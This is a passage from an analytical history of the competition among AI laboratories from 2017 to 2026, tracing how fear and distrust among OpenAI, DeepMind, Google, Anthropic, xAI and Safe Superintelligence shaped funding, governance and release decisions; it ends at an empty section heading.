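On 31 January, after Karpathy sent him the count of conference papers, Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He thought that without dramatic action, everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance". Karpathy, who now worked for Musk, recommended attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which would serve as OpenAI's "cash cow". He argued that self-driving cars could earn enough to pay for AI research on Google's scale, and he saw no other way to reach that scale within a decade.

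Karpathy also warned that OpenAI might be "making things worse" if it could not seriously compete but kept publishing, because Google could copy any advance and use it on a far larger scale. For example, Sutskever had reported as good news in July 2017 that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's published algorithms to teach simulated figures to run over obstacles.

Musk forwarded Karpathy's message to Brockman and Sutskever and called it "exactly right". He added that even with Tesla, the chance of being a counterweight to Google was small, but "it just isn't zero". He left OpenAI's board on 20 February. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, testified that at the farewell meeting Musk seemed to want to "race towards AGI" and was worried about DeepMind and Hassabis (Field, 2026).

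Musk's treatment of OpenAI, DeepMind's nearest challenger, is hard to explain if DeepMind was the greatest danger. He recruited Karpathy from OpenAI in June 2017, writing that its people were "gonna want to kill me". That October he told a Neuralink co-founder to feel free to hire from OpenAI too. When he left OpenAI, he told Zilis he would try to move three or four more people to Tesla, and that OpenAI had little chance of being "a serious force" if he focused on AI at Tesla.

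Musk may have sincerely believed that only Tesla could pay for the contest with Google. In November 2018 he gave the same reason privately to Gabe Newell, co-founder of the game company Valve, who had no part in the quarrel over OpenAI. Musk wrote that he had lost confidence in OpenAI as "an effective counterweight" and hoped that Tesla had "a dark horse chance to keep Google honest". But he also controlled Tesla, and he had turned to it after failing to get control of OpenAI. Both his fear of Google and his wish for control would have led him to Tesla, so his choice does not show which mattered more.

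### "Slow Demis down"

While Musk was leaving OpenAI, Zilis asked him whether she should stay close to it "to keep info flowing", and he said yes. On 16 February 2018 she wrote to him that there was "a very low probability of a good future" if someone didn't "slow Demis down". She thought that Musk underestimated his own ability to influence Hassabis and that it would be irresponsible not to find a way to "slow or alter his path".

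OpenAI's founders had planned to get ahead of DeepMind, but Zilis was proposing to slow it down. In the race model, this would appeal to someone who fears the leader's success, because slowing the leader need not require anyone to cut their own precautions. She did not say how it could be done. Musk doubted that he could do it "in a meaningful way" and suggested talking by phone. No published document records such a call or any action that followed it.

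Some of what Zilis believed about Hassabis came from gossip. In July 2018 she passed on a rumour that people at DeepMind avoided company email because they thought Hassabis might spy on them, and that some met in a London coffee shop without their phones. She had heard it from Altman and another friend. The exhibits contain no evidence for the rumour, but it shows how people who already distrusted Hassabis shared stories about him.

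On 26 December 2018 Musk emailed OpenAI's leaders that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, OpenAI's chance of being relevant to DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%." Several hundred million dollars would not be enough, he wrote, because "this needs billions per year immediately or forget it". He linked to an article about AlphaZero and wrote, "Unfortunately, humanity's future is in the hands of Demis." OpenAI blacked out the name when it published the email, but the court's copy includes it.

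Altman replied, without disputing the comparison, that OpenAI had a good plan and a way to get the capital but was not moving fast enough. He asked to discuss how to raise the percentage. Musk answered that OpenAI was "not a serious counterweight" and would only fall further behind.

Musk was right about the money, since OpenAI did go on to raise billions, but he judged the research poorly. His email didn't mention language, although Altman had told him nine days earlier that OpenAI was making fast progress on it and hoped to have "a good dialogue bot" the next year. That took four years, but ChatGPT did far more for OpenAI's position than any game did.

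### The Charter's promise to stop

In January 2018, while pressing Musk for a major expansion, Brockman wrote that OpenAI was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". The OpenAI Charter, published on 9 April 2018, turned this into a policy. OpenAI said it was concerned about late-stage AGI development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety ...". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

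This stop-and-assist clause was an unusual promise for a laboratory. It addressed the main danger in the race model, because a leader has no reason to cut corners if the follower will help it instead of overtaking it. But the promise had three weaknesses.

The Charter's clause on assisting a value-aligned project that came close to AGI first left OpenAI to decide which projects were value-aligned. In 2018 DeepMind was the project most likely to reach AGI first, and seven months earlier Brockman and Sutskever had written that they feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis. If DeepMind had come close, the Charter would have let them refuse to help. The clause was most likely to apply to rivals that OpenAI trusted, and in the race model, low enmity already makes a race with such rivals less dangerous.

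The promise also applied only at the end of the race. A laboratory could compete for years without breaking it, and by then its rivals might have spent less on safety to keep up. It would also be difficult to judge when the end was near. In February 2016, Musk put DeepMind's chance of success within two or three years at more than 10% but less than 50%. That estimate would not have met the threshold, and he had little evidence for it.

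In the Charter, OpenAI also committed to staying "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy and safety advocacy alone would be "insufficient". This is plausible, since companies and governments may pay more attention to a leading developer. But it meant that OpenAI had to keep pace with Google even though it worried about the effects of such competition between laboratories.

Some former employees later doubted that the company's leaders meant what the Charter promised. Twelve of them made a court filing, and Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, in a declaration supporting it, accused Altman of lying to staff about another matter and thought he was probably insincere about the Charter too. Markov had by then joined Anthropic, a competitor, and he inferred the insincerity about the Charter from the other alleged lie. During Musk's lawsuit, according to The Decoder, OpenAI's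 lawyers argued that concerns about an AI race at the expense of safety were irrelevant to the case. Their argument concerned what the jury should hear and did not withdraw the Charter's promise.

### The capped-profit company

By March 2018 Altman was designing an investment with capped returns. Zilis told Musk that the cap would be 50 times the amount invested, and that four or five large corporations were interested and seemed willing to invest "just for access reasons".

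OpenAI announced the result, OpenAI LP, in March 2019. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times their money, twice the limit Altman had considered a year earlier. Any returns above the 100-times limit would belong to the original nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when the interests of investors and the mission might conflict.

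In its draft announcement, OpenAI said that it had to grow faster than planned because of "the exponential growth of compute investments in the field". It needed billions of dollars and had been unable to raise that much as a nonprofit. Sutskever had made the same argument in his memo, but had named Google and Facebook. OpenAI also repeated that it would merge with a value-aligned organisation to avoid a race, even if investors received nothing.

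The first investors were Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman, who had attended the only meeting of DeepMind's safety board. An early term sheet advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody knew what role money would play after AGI. Altman told Musk he would probably take no shares, to avoid conflicts of interest. Musk asked only that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in the company. At the trial he said he had not had an issue with a capped structure, according to *Musk asked Shivon Zilis to stay ‘close and friendly’ with OpenAI* (2026).

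The cap limited profits but still allowed very large ones. The company could therefore seek sums that no donor would give, which addressed the funding problem that the charity had been unable to solve.

### Microsoft's first billion

Microsoft began helping OpenAI in 2016. That September it offered OpenAI computing time for $10 million over three years, against a list price of $60 million, if OpenAI would evaluate and promote Microsoft's products. Musk wrote that the terms made him "feel nauseous". He wanted no contract, so that either side could leave at any time. Microsoft dropped the demand for promotion.

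By December 2018, OpenAI was buying computing power from Google, the company it had been founded to oppose. Altman told Musk that month that he was working on a deal to switch to Microsoft. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, the start of a commitment that had reached about $13 billion by early 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

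Altman gave his reason most plainly in a text to Musk in October 2020. He wrote that there was "no way we can hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars" and that Microsoft still seemed to offer the money "with the least compromise". Altman was defending himself and knew well that Musk feared DeepMind, so he may have chosen the comparison to suit him. But OpenAI had been comparing itself with Google in terms of resources since Sutskever's memo, and the explanation fits what OpenAI had done.

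Microsoft wanted to avoid being left behind by Google, which had outbid it for Hinton's company in 2012. Nadella testified that Microsoft had tracked DeepMind because neural networks showed promise of breakthroughs in fields such as language translation, and that it had been waiting to see "how we could also participate". GeekWire's review of more than 200 court documents found that Microsoft had pursued, rebuffed and backed OpenAI at different times. In his quoted testimony, Nadella described a company that wanted access to a valuable technology, and he did not mention an AGI dictatorship. In 2023, Microsoft's planners were aiming for a return of $92 billion.

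OpenAI had sought billions of dollars because it feared Google, and Microsoft had a reason to provide them because it competed with Google commercially. The arrangement made OpenAI dependent on a large technology company, which its founders had wanted to avoid. In September 2020, after Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to OpenAI's language model GPT-3, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Altman replied that OpenAI could still release its work itself, and Musk suggested that it "at least change the name".

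## DeepMind's response, 2015 to 2022

### One project under oversight

By 2020, OpenAI's leaders had spent five years measuring their laboratory against DeepMind. Much of the evidence of how DeepMind's leaders saw OpenAI comes from Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*. According to Software Engineering Daily's *Demis Hassabis and the Race to Build AI with Sebastian Mallaby* (2026), Mallaby talked to Hassabis for more than thirty hours. He also drew on rivals and on Suleyman, who was by then estranged from Hassabis. The conversations with Hassabis began as ChatGPT was taking off, so he was describing earlier events in hindsight.

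Before 2015, Hassabis hoped that a single project would carry out the last and most dangerous stage of AI development. The best researchers would work on it together under outside oversight, and with no competitor close behind, they could take as long as safety required. Writers on AI risk call a single body with that much power over the future a singleton. Huxiu reported that when Hassabis was seeking Musk's investment, he presented DeepMind as a Manhattan Project and himself as its Oppenheimer.

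Musk called much the same arrangement "one mind to rule the world". He and Hassabis disagreed more about whether anyone should trust the people in charge than about what DeepMind was trying to become. The oversight board was supposed to create that trust. After turning down Musk's bid for DeepMind, Hassabis invited him to join the board, a decision that both Hassabis and Google came to regret, according to Huxiu. Hassabis let Musk host the board's only meeting, at SpaceX, hoping to keep potential rivals inside the project.

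The plan was already in trouble by then because Facebook and Baidu had their own laboratories. But neither company had declared AGI as its goal or was likely to attract researchers whose main concern was safety, whereas OpenAI did both. In February 2016 Brockman named the two top scientists his laboratory still lacked, Ian Goodfellow of Google Brain and Alex Graves, whom he called "a DeepMind loyalist" (*OpenAI Email Archives*). Hassabis needed researchers like these to want to work in one place, and OpenAI now gave them an alternative.

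He later told Mallaby that the race had become "insane", but took some comfort from there being "only a few leading actors", who all knew one another.

### Project Mario

The single-project plan also required Google to behave well if DeepMind succeeded, and DeepMind's founders did not want to depend on that. Google owned the company outright, and the oversight board had stopped meeting. The founders spent years negotiating for more independence, a campaign Mallaby calls Project Mario.

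The public learned of the talks in May 2021, when Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal that they had failed. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) describes two of the structures that DeepMind's leaders had proposed, a partial spin-out and a legal form that nonprofit groups normally use. Olson reported that the founders did not think a single company should control AI as powerful as they were trying to build.

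Google's parent company, Alphabet, called off the talks in late April 2021. An ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. The founders had asked for independent overseers when they sold the company in 2014, and the new arrangement gave them less than Google had originally promised.

Google had a financial reason to refuse DeepMind independence. It was paying for DeepMind's large losses and badly wanted to earn something from its research, according to *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021). An independent DeepMind would have had to find other funding or persuade Google to keep paying for a laboratory it no longer controlled. In March 2019, while DeepMind's leaders were seeking a structure like a charity's, OpenAI's leaders were adding a company to their charity because donors would not give enough.

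Project Mario grew out of distrust between DeepMind and Google that predated OpenAI. DeepMind's founders had demanded oversight of Google before Altman first wrote to Musk. This makes Musk's fear of Google look more reasonable, since the people building the technology inside the company shared a version of it. The project also weakens Musk's case against Hassabis, because someone planning an "AGI dictatorship" might want independence from Google but would have little reason to propose a nonprofit structure to get it.

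Hassabis told Mallaby that he had wanted a "trustless" arrangement, one that would keep AI safe even if nobody involved trusted anyone else. After the failure, he came to think that this was unrealistic for three reasons. A governance board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch". A charter would probably set the wrong limits, because nobody could know years in advance what the technology would be able to do. And bargaining for such protections did damage, because asking for them "implies that you can't trust the other person". He decided to work more closely with Google, so that he would have earned some trust and be "at the table" when a safety question came up. He described this as moving from idealist to realist.

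Hassabis had reasons to accept the outcome. He had lost the negotiation, and he was running Google's main AI laboratory when he gave this account. He moved from chief executive to chairman only in August 2026, as Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported. Taking part in decisions also helps only if the others want to listen, and at SpaceX in 2015 Page and Schmidt had dismissed Suleyman's warnings about jobs. But his doubts about boards and charters are hard to reject, and they also apply to OpenAI, whose Charter relied on its directors to recognise when to stop competing and then to give up the chance of winning.

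### The Partnership on AI

In September 2016, Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI. They said it would develop good practices for AI, improve the public's understanding of it, and provide a place to discuss its effects on people and society. In January 2018, Brockman told Musk that Hassabis had created it to draw attention away from OpenAI.

Brockman's suspicion had some basis. OpenAI's leaders thought that good intentions gave them one of their main advantages in hiring. On launch day Altman told Musk that recruits were dismissing DeepMind's offers because DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. An industry body devoted to benefiting society would reduce that advantage. Google had also noticed what OpenAI was saying in public. In May 2016, according to court exhibits described by The Verge, Brockman wrote that Google's policy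 staff wanted to speak to him, apparently because they feared that OpenAI would "build a public narrative that it's wrong to have any closed-source AI". He planned to reassure them that OpenAI did not object to companies keeping their work private and might earn revenue itself one day.

The partnership's membership makes his explanation less likely. Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft all competed with Google and had no obvious reason to help Hassabis outshine a small nonprofit. Microsoft was offering OpenAI cheap computing time that same month. In January 2017 the partnership also appointed Dario Amodei, an OpenAI researcher, to its board, which would be an odd choice if its purpose was to push OpenAI aside.

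Google and DeepMind may well have joined the partnership partly to answer public worries about AI that OpenAI had helped to raise. OpenAI would then be one cause of the partnership, but not necessarily its target. Nothing in the published record supports Brockman's stronger claim about what Hassabis intended.

### Games, proteins and language

DeepMind chose its research direction before it had a rival. In his business plan for the company, Hassabis listed the idea that "language is intelligence expressed" among "mistaken yet highly influential hypotheses". He favoured reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones earn a reward. In an interview with Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026), he called games "the perfect proving ground" for DeepMind's early ideas.

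According to *The Infinity Machine*, an extract from Mallaby's book in UX Magazine, Hassabis doubted that a machine could become intelligent by reading, partly because of what researchers call the grounding problem. An AI system of the 1990s might store the statement that a dog has legs, but it could not connect the word "legs" with the legs in a picture of a dog. Hassabis thought that a machine would have to act in the world, or in a simulation of it, to understand something like weight. He now thinks he misjudged this, partly because people with experience of the world test and correct language models.

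His other reason was that human life seemed too varied for any collection of text to cover. He would once have guessed that describing all possible human behaviour would take about 10⁵⁰ bits of information. The internet contains roughly 14 trillion words, or about 10¹³, and that turned out to be enough to capture most human behaviour. He told Mallaby he would have expected a model trained on all that text to be "pathetic".

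These were scientific mistakes unrelated to OpenAI, and they slowed DeepMind's work on language. DeepMind could also work very fast without a competitor. According to Huxiu, Hassabis set extreme goals and drove large teams to meet them quickly. The AlphaGo team at first wanted only to beat other Go programs, but Hassabis insisted that it beat human professionals. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol three months after OpenAI's launch, too soon for OpenAI to have had much influence on the result.

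DeepMind built AlphaFold to predict the shapes of proteins, a fifty-year-old problem in biology on which OpenAI was not competing. In 2018 the first version won CASP, an international contest in protein prediction, with a score of about 60 out of 100. John Jumper, who then took over the project, wanted to use the transformer, a neural network design that Google Brain had published in 2017. The second version scored 92.4, about as accurate as laboratory measurement with X-rays. Hassabis and Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

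In 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind still had similar ideas about how to reach AGI. That July, Sutskever predicted that researchers would discover the algorithm for AGI by experimenting "in a competitive multiagent simulation", where programs learn by playing against one another, which was consistent with Hassabis's approach. According to Huxiu, Sutskever saw the value of the transformer as soon as it appeared and moved OpenAI's research to language, though OpenAI was still training programs to play Dota in 2019. He reasoned that a program that could accurately predict the next word of any text must have learned something about the world the text describes. Google, which had invented the transformer, at first used it mainly for translation.

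### DeepMind turns to language models

DeepMind's leaders thought little of OpenAI's early work, including its first two language models, GPT-1 and GPT-2. Huxiu, drawing on Mallaby's book, reported that a researcher who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in autumn 2019 tried to change Hassabis's mind. The researcher knew that OpenAI was building a much larger successor to GPT-2 but could not say so, so he sent Hassabis "Language Is Enough", an article he had published while at OpenAI. DeepMind was then busy with the computer game StarCraft.

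In 2020 DeepMind began building a large language model with a target of 64 billion parameters, the numbers that a neural network learns in training. Soon afterwards OpenAI published GPT-3, which had 175 billion. According to Huxiu, GPT-3 made Hassabis and his staff more competitive, and they raised their target to 280 billion. DeepMind described the finished model, Gopher, in December 2021.

If this sequence is right, DeepMind was already working on language before GPT-3, and GPT-3 led it to make the project more than four times as large. OpenAI may also have influenced the start of that work, through GPT-2 and the researcher who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind.

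It is less clear that this was racing. A laboratory that sees a competitor's experiment succeed learns something about what works, and has good reason to use it even if it has no fear of losing. DeepMind's next paper, in March 2022, looks more like science than racing. The table compares its new model, Chinchilla, with the two earlier ones. Tokens are the words and fragments of words on which a model trains. The last column gives the approximate number of calculations, using the standard formula of six times the parameters multiplied by the tokens.

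| Model | Published | Parameters | Training tokens | Calculations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | December 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | March 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ |

Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and needed only slightly more computation to train, but it performed better on most tests because it was trained on more than four times as much text. OpenAI's researchers had advised in 2020 that a laboratory with more compute should spend most of it on a bigger model, but DeepMind found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. DeepMind published this finding, which allowed any developer, including OpenAI, to get a better model for the same money.

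### How one-sided the race was

Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) portrays Musk as obsessed and Hassabis as more interested in curing diseases and making discoveries. That contrast is fair for the years up to 2019. OpenAI's founders set salaries, planned demonstrations and sought billions of dollars with DeepMind in mind, and Altman still offered Musk "some mild Demis updates" in March 2019. The record for DeepMind contains an alleged plan for counteroffers in December 2015, a polite email about the dangers of open-source AI, and Hassabis's later anger at being double-crossed. None of this shows that DeepMind changed its research or cut its precautions to stay ahead of OpenAI.

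DeepMind's lead could explain this even if its leaders were no wiser or less competitive than OpenAI's. Before Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, admitted in an internal memo that the company was far behind Google and DeepMind. Microsoft's search team had spent six months failing to reproduce Google's translation results. The race model predicts that a leader that far ahead can be careful without falling behind. Even Musk had written OpenAI off by the end of 2018, and Hassabis had little reason to disagree.

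GPT-3 made the rivalry more mutual, but only in research. Huxiu describes the contest of 2020 and 2021 as one between specialists showing one another what they could do by publishing papers. DeepMind did not offer Gopher as a product. In September 2022 it published a paper on its chatbot Sparrow, while Google was testing another chatbot, LaMDA, internally. Both held back from a public release. Earlier chatbots had caused several scandals, and that year a Google engineer had claimed that LaMDA was conscious.

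DeepMind had a working chatbot, Sparrow, but did not release it, even though it feared that OpenAI would reach AGI first. Its caution may have owed as much to concern for Google's reputation as to worry about AGI. About two months later, on 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT.

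## New labs and open competition, 2020 to 2026

Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees, was probably the competitor that hurried OpenAI into releasing ChatGPT. Between 2020 and 2024, people who had fallen out with OpenAI or its leaders started three new laboratories. They all reasoned, much as OpenAI's founders had about Google, that if the leading developer could not be trusted, they should start a better one.

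### Anthropic leaves OpenAI

Dario Amodei, a guest at the 2015 dinner in Menlo Park, worked at Google Brain before he joined OpenAI. At OpenAI he became vice president of research and helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to an interview transcript in The Singju Post (2025). He left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and several other colleagues.

Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that the group had believed at OpenAI that models would keep improving as developers used more compute, and that somebody had to work on making them safe as well as bigger. He was blunter in July 2025, when he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that a company's leaders must be trustworthy and sincere, and that anyone working for a leader who isn't is contributing to something bad.

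His distrust therefore concerned carelessness and Altman's honesty more than the monopoly Musk had feared, though he came to share that fear. In January 2026 he ranked AI companies themselves as the next risk after authoritarian governments and admitted that this was "somewhat awkward" for the head of one to say, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported.

Others also point to Altman. Musk said in July 2026 that Anthropic's founders had left because they lost trust in Altman's leadership, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). Musk was hardly neutral, since he had just lost a lawsuit against Altman and was renting data centre capacity to Anthropic. But the journalist Kevin Roose reached a similar view in his book *The AGI Chronicles*. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) summarises Roose's portrait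 of Amodei as a man who thinks he is building the bomb and must finish before "the reckless" do, though VandeHei could not tell whether "the reckless" meant China or Altman.

The founders also had a commercial opportunity, because they knew how to build large language models when few people did. In 2021 they raised $124 million in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind. Moskovitz, whom Altman had once wanted on OpenAI's board, and Schmidt, who had dismissed Suleyman's warnings at SpaceX, also invested. By April 2023 Anthropic was telling potential investors that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch, according to a pitch document that TechCrunch obtained.

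Distrust explains why the group left better than it explains why they trained frontier models, since they could have set up a safety research institute that trained none. Anthropic has argued that researchers need the most capable models to study their dangers. That may be true, but it means Anthropic has to keep up with the companies it worries about. In February 2025, days before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior safety staff warned Amodei that people might use the model to help create biological weapons. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Anthropic was sprinting to keep pace with its competitors at the time.

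### The hurry to release ChatGPT

In late 2022 OpenAI heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Altman immediately directed employees to fast-track a competing product. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later. The Reuters investigation, which appeared in BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), concluded that without this rivalry the boom in generative AI might not have come so quickly.

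The four sources are anonymous and were recalling events more than three years old. However, The Atlantic had described the same rumour about Anthropic in November 2023. In February 2023, The New York Times had reported that OpenAI's executives feared competitors would release chatbots before its next model, GPT-4, was ready. According to the Times, staff updated an existing chatbot and launched it 13 days after getting the order. These accounts may share some sources, but the earliest appeared before OpenAI and Anthropic were competing to sell shares.

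Rivalry brought the release forward, perhaps by a few months, but it did not produce the technology. Nobody builds such a system from nothing in two weeks, and Altman had been hoping for a good "dialogue bot" since 2018.

In March 2023, Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude, its chatbot, in spring 2022 and had decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. If so, OpenAI rushed to beat a product that Anthropic was holding back. Similarly, during OpenAI's launch week in December 2015, Altman raised salaries to compete with DeepMind counteroffers that may never have been made.

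Anthropic's restraint did little to delay open competition. UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Anthropic opened Claude to customers on 14 March, the day OpenAI released GPT-4.

### Google's alarm, Bard and the merger

In December 2022, while Google's chatbots were still unreleased, The New York Times reported that the company's managers had declared a "code red". They feared for Google's search business, since people who get an answer from a chatbot may not click on advertisements. This commercial fear made Google act faster than seven years of competition over AGI had. Page and Brin, who had given up their executive jobs in 2019, came back for meetings about how to respond.

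Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. Bard made a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope in its first advertisement, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Microsoft had meanwhile added OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. Nadella told The Verge he wanted people to know "we made them dance", referring to Google.

Google's staff had tested Bard before its public release in March. In April Bloomberg reported that one employee had called it "worse than useless" and asked managers not to launch it, and that another had received advice on scuba diving that could have caused serious injury or death. The head of Google's AI governance group overruled a risk assessment that found Bard was not ready. Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority, and it did label Bard an experiment. Still, Google released a product over its own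 reviewers' objections because a competitor had already released one, which fits the definition of a race better than anything DeepMind had done before 2022. The harm at issue was bad advice, though, which is much less serious than losing control of AGI.

On 20 April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, said the combination would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". Hassabis, who two years earlier had been trying to get DeepMind out of Google's control, became chief executive of the new Google DeepMind. He gained Google Brain's researchers and no longer had to compete with them for scarce computers, a shortage Sutskever had noticed from OpenAI in 2017. In return, his laboratory became responsible for Gemini, the model Google's products would depend on.

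The Financial Times reported in February 2023 that Google had invested about $300 million in Anthropic, a rival lab. OpenAI's founders had wanted a counterweight to Google, and Google now owned part of one of OpenAI's competitors.

### Musk starts xAI

Musk registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023. Later that month he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asking every laboratory to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He had been warning about AI for a decade and may have wanted a pause regardless of xAI, but it would also have helped him compete with those laboratories, because xAI had not yet trained a model.

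He gave his reasons in the April interview with Tucker Carlson. He accused OpenAI of training its AI to lie, by which he meant making it politically correct, and said that Google did not take safety seriously. He wanted to offer a third option, a "maximum truth-seeking AI" that would try to understand the universe. When he presented the company in July, he said he had long been reluctant to work on AGI but now saw a choice between watching and taking part, the same argument Altman had made to him in May 2015.

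OpenAI's side saw Musk as an ambitious competitor. During the trial, Axios pointed out that he was asking jurors to distrust OpenAI's profit motive while running a for-profit rival. Judge Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers she suspected that a number of people "do not want to put the future of humanity in Mr. Musk's hands".

Musk probably founded xAI more out of opportunity and a wish for control than out of distrust of Altman, though the distrust was real and he had sent his text about a "bait and switch" a month before ChatGPT was released. He had tried to run OpenAI in 2017 and to absorb it into Tesla in 2018, and he founded xAI only after ChatGPT had shown how much such a company might be worth. He first set xAI up as a benefit corporation, which has a legal duty to consider the public good as well as profit. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had dropped this status by May 2024, while Musk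 was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose.

### Sutskever and Safe Superintelligence

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Sutskever voted to dismiss him. In a deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever said he had written the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, Sutskever said he regretted his part, and Altman returned within five days.

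During those days OpenAI's directors and Anthropic discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of both companies. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea but that other directors were more supportive, and that the talks ended over practical obstacles. The talks were the closest OpenAI had come to the kind of union its Charter imagined, although nobody claimed that Anthropic was within two years of AGI. The directors considered the merger because they had lost confidence in their chief executive.

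Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had led a safety team with him, resigned the same week and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike then joined Anthropic. In June Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross, a former head of AI at Apple, and Daniel Levy, another OpenAI researcher. They promised to build one product, a safe superintelligence, and to sell nothing before it was ready. Sutskever told Bloomberg that this would keep the company out of a "competitive rat race".

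Distrust explains more here than at xAI, because a founder interested mainly in profit would not normally promise investors years without revenue. But Sutskever was objecting to commercial pressure as much as to Altman, and leaving cost him little. He kept his OpenAI shares, and by April 2025 investors valued his new company at $32 billion, though it had no product. That valuation also suggests that investors were ready to fund many laboratories, whatever their founders' motives. Gross left in the summer of 2025 for Meta, Facebook's parent company, which had tried to buy Sutskever's company.

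Sutskever was trying to avoid the race, but he added another developer with the same goal. His secrecy may have done less harm than competing openly would have, because his rivals could not see how much progress he had made.

### A contest for the stock market

By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were competing for investors as well as customers. Both were preparing to go public, and each wanted to go first, because the first company to list would influence how investors valued the other and help establish its own chief executive as the leading voice on AI. Many advisers expected OpenAI to go first, but Anthropic announced a confidential filing on 1 June and OpenAI followed a week later. BNN Bloomberg reported that executives at both companies had pressed their bankers for information about the other's plans. Some banks put up internal barriers between the teams working on the two offerings.

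The personal distrust was older than this contest, but the contest made it harder for a company to act on its doubts. Slowing down would now disappoint shareholders and bankers as well as researchers, and might give the lead to the person its founders trusted least. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blames the schism between the two companies for a "race-like dynamic" towards more powerful models. Amodei's co-founders had left OpenAI partly because they thought it was too careless, and the company they started became its most dangerous competitor.

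Musk drew a similar conclusion about his own role. In July 2026 he told Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's near-total control of AI. Instead, he said, OpenAI had led to Anthropic, and the two companies had together sped up the race he had hoped to slow. The News International paraphrased him as saying that every path in AI now leads towards faster development.

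Musk had reasons to say this, since it cast his former partners' company as a mistake, but the admission is unusual because it makes his own 2015 decision part of the cause. His statement is strongest as evidence about the number of competitors, since Anthropic's founders met and learned their trade at OpenAI, and Anthropic as it exists could not have come about without it. His explanation left out xAI, which he had founded himself. As a remedy, he proposed giving the leading laboratories a week or two to examine one another's models before release, reasoning that a rival has every reason to find the faults. OpenAI and Anthropic had tried something similar in the summer of 2025, when each tested the other's public models and published its findings.

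### Hassabis becomes chair

Google's Gemini briefly overtook its competitors in November 2025 and then fell behind again. At a staff meeting in April 2026, Brin urged hundreds of Google DeepMind employees to move faster. By August, Google had delayed its next flagship model by two months because it still lagged in areas such as coding. On 5 August, it announced that Hassabis would become chair, with fewer management duties, and that his deputy, Koray Kavukcuoglu, would run the laboratory. The two original technical leaders of Gemini left at the same time to found a start-up.

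In 2026, The Business Times published *Race to regain AI model supremacy*, a Reuters article based on interviews with seven people who knew about the work on Gemini. The article linked the changes to Google's effort to regain the lead and called them a further erosion of DeepMind's autonomy. The day after the announcement, managers told staff that some teams would move from DeepMind to Google itself.

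After Project Mario failed, Hassabis gave up on formal independence in the hope that working closely with Google would earn him influence within the company. He still has that influence as chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, but he no longer runs the laboratory day to day, and the 2014 acquisition terms did not prevent Google from reorganising it. He may have wanted the change, since he always preferred science to running products. If so, the change is weaker evidence of pressure from Google, but it still shows that DeepMind's independence depended on his position in the company.

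### Rivals agree to slow down

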